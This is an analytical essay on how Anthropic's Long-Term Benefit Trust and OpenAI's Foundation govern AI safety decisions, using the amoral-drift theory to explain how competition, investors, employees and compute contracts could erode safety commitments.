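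The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep Anthropic to its mission. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In late October, one seat was empty and the four trustees were national security expert Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems fair, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees.

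Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors but has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If Dario Amodei wanted to end a training delay early, the trustees couldn't forbid it. They would have to elect directors willing to overrule him.

In October the trust didn't have a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing, counts three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one empty trust seat. Under that charter the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided a split between the two groups.

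The trust does not fully control its fourth seat. When it fills one "designated" seat among its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. If the employees sided with the committee, the trust could count on only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz may mean this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

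### The clause for removing the trust

Shareholders can also change the trust or take away its powers without its consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls this a "failsafe" that requires a supermajority of shareholders. The required majority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. The article gives no figure, and Fried and Reiter still couldn't find one in May 2026. The clause isn't in the pre-listing charter, and loops presumes it is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published.

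Fried and Reiter approve of the clause, which they call a "kill switch". The trustees and the directors they choose are less likely to go too far because they know shareholders could remove them for it. Fried and Reiter accept that this also makes the trustees weaker protectors of the mission, but they doubt that a large majority would use the clause when humanity really was in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

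That reassurance works best when everyone can see the danger. But a board would often have to delay a model on disputed evidence, to prevent harm that would fall mostly on people outside the company. Investors would be certain of the cost and could honestly doubt the benefit. They might then see the trustees as unreasonable in the cases Anthropic created the trust to handle.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from before the listing, makes the opposite complaint to Fried and Reiter's. It argues that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach the supermajority easily, and that nobody can judge the safeguard without knowing the threshold. The *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* chapter adds that the trust's agreement lets the company and large, long-standing shareholders sue the trustees to enforce it, but they are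 the least likely to sue trustees for tolerating something dangerous and profitable.

The new share classes address part of the complaint, since Amazon and Google mainly hold nonvoting shares. If the clause uses the same votes as most shareholder decisions, the public's 49.9% can't reach even a simple majority, so nobody can abolish the trust without the founders. Its survival would then depend mainly on the founders, the people it is supposed to watch. They would still need some public support, since a threshold of 75%, for example, would require their 50.1% and about half of the Class A votes.

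### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's investors have tried to weaken the non-profit that controls it. In December 2024, the company announced a plan to turn the non-profit into a large shareholder without control and to remove the cap on investors' profits, apparently in part because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the non-profit, objected to its loss of control. The investors got the cap removed, but the non-profit kept control.

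OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, while Microsoft owned 27% and other investors and staff owned 47%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's mission and certain major transactions.

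Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. Based on shareholdings in October 2025, Microsoft held 36% of those votes, so the other holders couldn't have removed anyone without its support. The Foundation could also replace a dismissed director with someone who shared the same views, so Fried and Reiter consider this power weak.

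Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. It considers the most important to be the requirement that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. Under OpenAI's charter, directors making these decisions "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Anthropic's directors, by contrast, may weigh safety against profit and choose profit.

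Other conditions let the Foundation's safety and security committee halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, were not on that board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also warn the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

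| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | Trust: four of seven; founders: usually the other three | Foundation: all |
| What directors must consider on safety | Mission, shareholders and other people affected | Mission only |
| Outside body that can halt a release | None | Foundation's safety committee |
| What outside investors can do to the board | Very little while most founders agree | Remove some directors, whom the Foundation then replaces |

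OpenAI's safety decisions have stronger formal protection than Anthropic's, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people run the business and supervise it. Fortune (2026) describes the current board as Altman's selection. Fried told Fortune that these directors were "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon, but that a structure has to work for their successors too.

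The attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that their offices have the will, resources or political influence to do this well, and note that few others could bring a case. The safety condition may therefore do little to make reluctant directors act, though it gives a strong defence to directors who want to stop a release.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held. OpenAI's losses were widening at the time, and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to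 list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Listing alone wouldn't give OpenAI's shareholders a vote on safety. But if investors would pay much less for the shares because of the Foundation's powers, OpenAI would have a reason to ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions before it listed. SoftBank's demand shows that such pressure can work even before a company goes public.

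### How good intentions could erode

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory, which they call "amoral drift", of why companies abandon their principles even when most of their owners share them. Their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describes a founder who is about to sell a company to the public. The company can operate in a "clean" way or in a "dirty" way that earns more but harms outsiders.

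Suppose the dirty way earns $100 million and does $40 million of damage, while the clean way earns $90 million and does none. Clean is better for society by $30 million. Hart and Zingales assume that people put some weight w on harm to others, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for treating it like a loss of their own. Someone who feels responsible for the decision chooses clean if

w > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage

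Here that ratio is 10 / 40, or 0.25. If most shareholders care about outsiders at least a quarter as much as about their own money, they will vote for the clean option.

In the model, people who had no part in the decision don't feel responsible for it, so they will pay full price for shares in a dirty company. The stock market therefore values the company at $100 million if it is dirty and $90 million if it is clean, even when most investors would vote for it to be clean.

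This gap makes the company a takeover target, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Say a bidder offers $95 million for the clean company and plans to make it dirty. Someone with a few hundred shares knows selling them won't decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and take the higher price. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins even though most of them would have voted against making the company dirty. Directors who expect such a bid can make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. They may do so even without a bidder, because many directors believe the law requires them to maximise shareholders' profits.

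A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay about $100 million for a company that would be worth $90 million afterwards. Takeover pressure therefore mostly pushes companies to become dirtier.

Hart and Zingales suggest that founders could protect a clean company with charter provisions, special voting shares or a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI have used versions of all of these. Because of founder control, no bidder can take over Anthropic against the founders' wishes. Directors of a public benefit corporation also can't claim that they are legally required to put profit first.

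Founder control doesn't guarantee that the founders will keep choosing the less harmful option. They still weigh the lost profit against the harm, and the profit at stake may grow much faster than their concern for other people. Hart and Zingales also note that founders will eventually lose control. At Anthropic, the trust would then face a board with staggered terms and public shareholders who could vote on the remaining seats.

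### Pressure without a vote

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people by taking power away from shareholders while giving shares to employees and cloud suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". An unhappy shareholder can sell, but researchers can leave with knowledge that the company can't easily replace, and a supplier may control the computers the company uses to train its models. OpenAI's directors ran into this problem in 2023, when they had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last.

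Pay could in principle encourage safety instead. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if accidents happen. But such pay usually depends on the next three years, and the worst harm might come later. Whoever measured safety would also control a great deal of money. The chapter also describes bonds that a company wouldn't have to repay if it met its social goals, and low-interest loans that would turn into shares if it abandoned its mission. Both would make a broken promise expensive for shareholders, but few investors may be willing to lend on such terms.

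Insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for about six months after a company lists. If Anthropic's employees accepted the usual term, they will be free to sell around the middle of May 2027. Those who plan to sell soon after that will care about the share price that spring, so a long safety delay announced in April might meet more resistance inside the company than the same delay announced in January. Edmans and colleagues found a similar pattern among chief executives, whose companies invested less in quarters when more of the executives' shares vested.

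The effect could later reverse, because employees who have sold enough shares to be financially secure can afford to quit over a decision they think is reckless. Many people also joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety, and the company could lose them if it dropped a precaution to lift its share price. Employees can push for or against precautions, depending largely on whom the company has hired.

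Computing contracts create more consistent pressure to grow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic currently earns from customers.

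A six-week delay does not threaten a company with that much cash, but a pause of a year or two could. If customers left for better models, Anthropic's revenue would stop growing while its expenses continued. Managers might then end the pause to keep the company solvent, even if no shareholder could vote against them.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power, which means more capital. Investors who can't vote can still make safety decisions more expensive by refusing to buy new shares or offering less for them. At the early December price, raising $100 billion would take new shares equal to about 5% of the company. At half that price, it would take 9%. The extra shares wouldn't weaken the founders' control, because new shares can't dilute Class F, but existing shareholders, including employees and the founders, would own a smaller part of the company.

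Rivals create a different problem by reducing how much good a sacrifice does. In the earlier example, the clean company prevents $40 million of damage. If a competitor would take over most of the dirty business and cause 80% of that damage anyway, choosing clean prevents only $8 million of damage and still costs $10 million. The required weight w rises to 10 / 8, or 1.25, so even a founder who cared about strangers' losses as much as their own would choose dirty.

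This argument can apply without a takeover, a greedy shareholder or a disloyal director, so control by well-meaning founders doesn't prevent its use. It is also easy to abuse, because each developer has to guess what the others would do and has a financial reason to assume the worst. If they all reason this way, they may all do something that each would have given up under a common rule.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

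Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows that a company can loosen a safety commitment before it has public shareholders, since its shares began trading nine months later. Under its earlier safety policy, Anthropic had promised to stop developing a model if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report of 24 February that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

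Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, explained the company's reasoning to Time magazine, saying that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. If a rival already offers an equally dangerous model, a pause by Anthropic prevents little of the harm and reduces the company's influence over the industry. A promise to pause regardless could also give the lead to a less careful developer.

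Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that the danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had kept its old promise. Under the new policy, much depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how its models compare with its rivals', and the company gains from judging that it isn't ahead.

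Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, and the timing supports their explanation. Anthropic had no share price to defend, and it wasn't short of money at the time, having announced $30 billion of new capital twelve days earlier. The planned listing may still have mattered, since a company that expects to sell shares to the public has a reason to drop promises that could put off investors. The change went ahead even though the trust already had the right to elect most of the board.

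The February decision is only a loose example of amoral drift. Hart and Zingales attribute such drift to takeovers and directors' mistaken beliefs about their duties, and neither visibly played a part here. The superstakeholder theory fits somewhat better, because employees and suppliers already owned valuable shares. But there is no public evidence that either group demanded the change, and competition explains the decision without pressure from them.

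Anthropic might still slow down alone without the promise, as its training delay in November showed. But Amodei chose that delay himself, and no outside shareholder could make him extend it.
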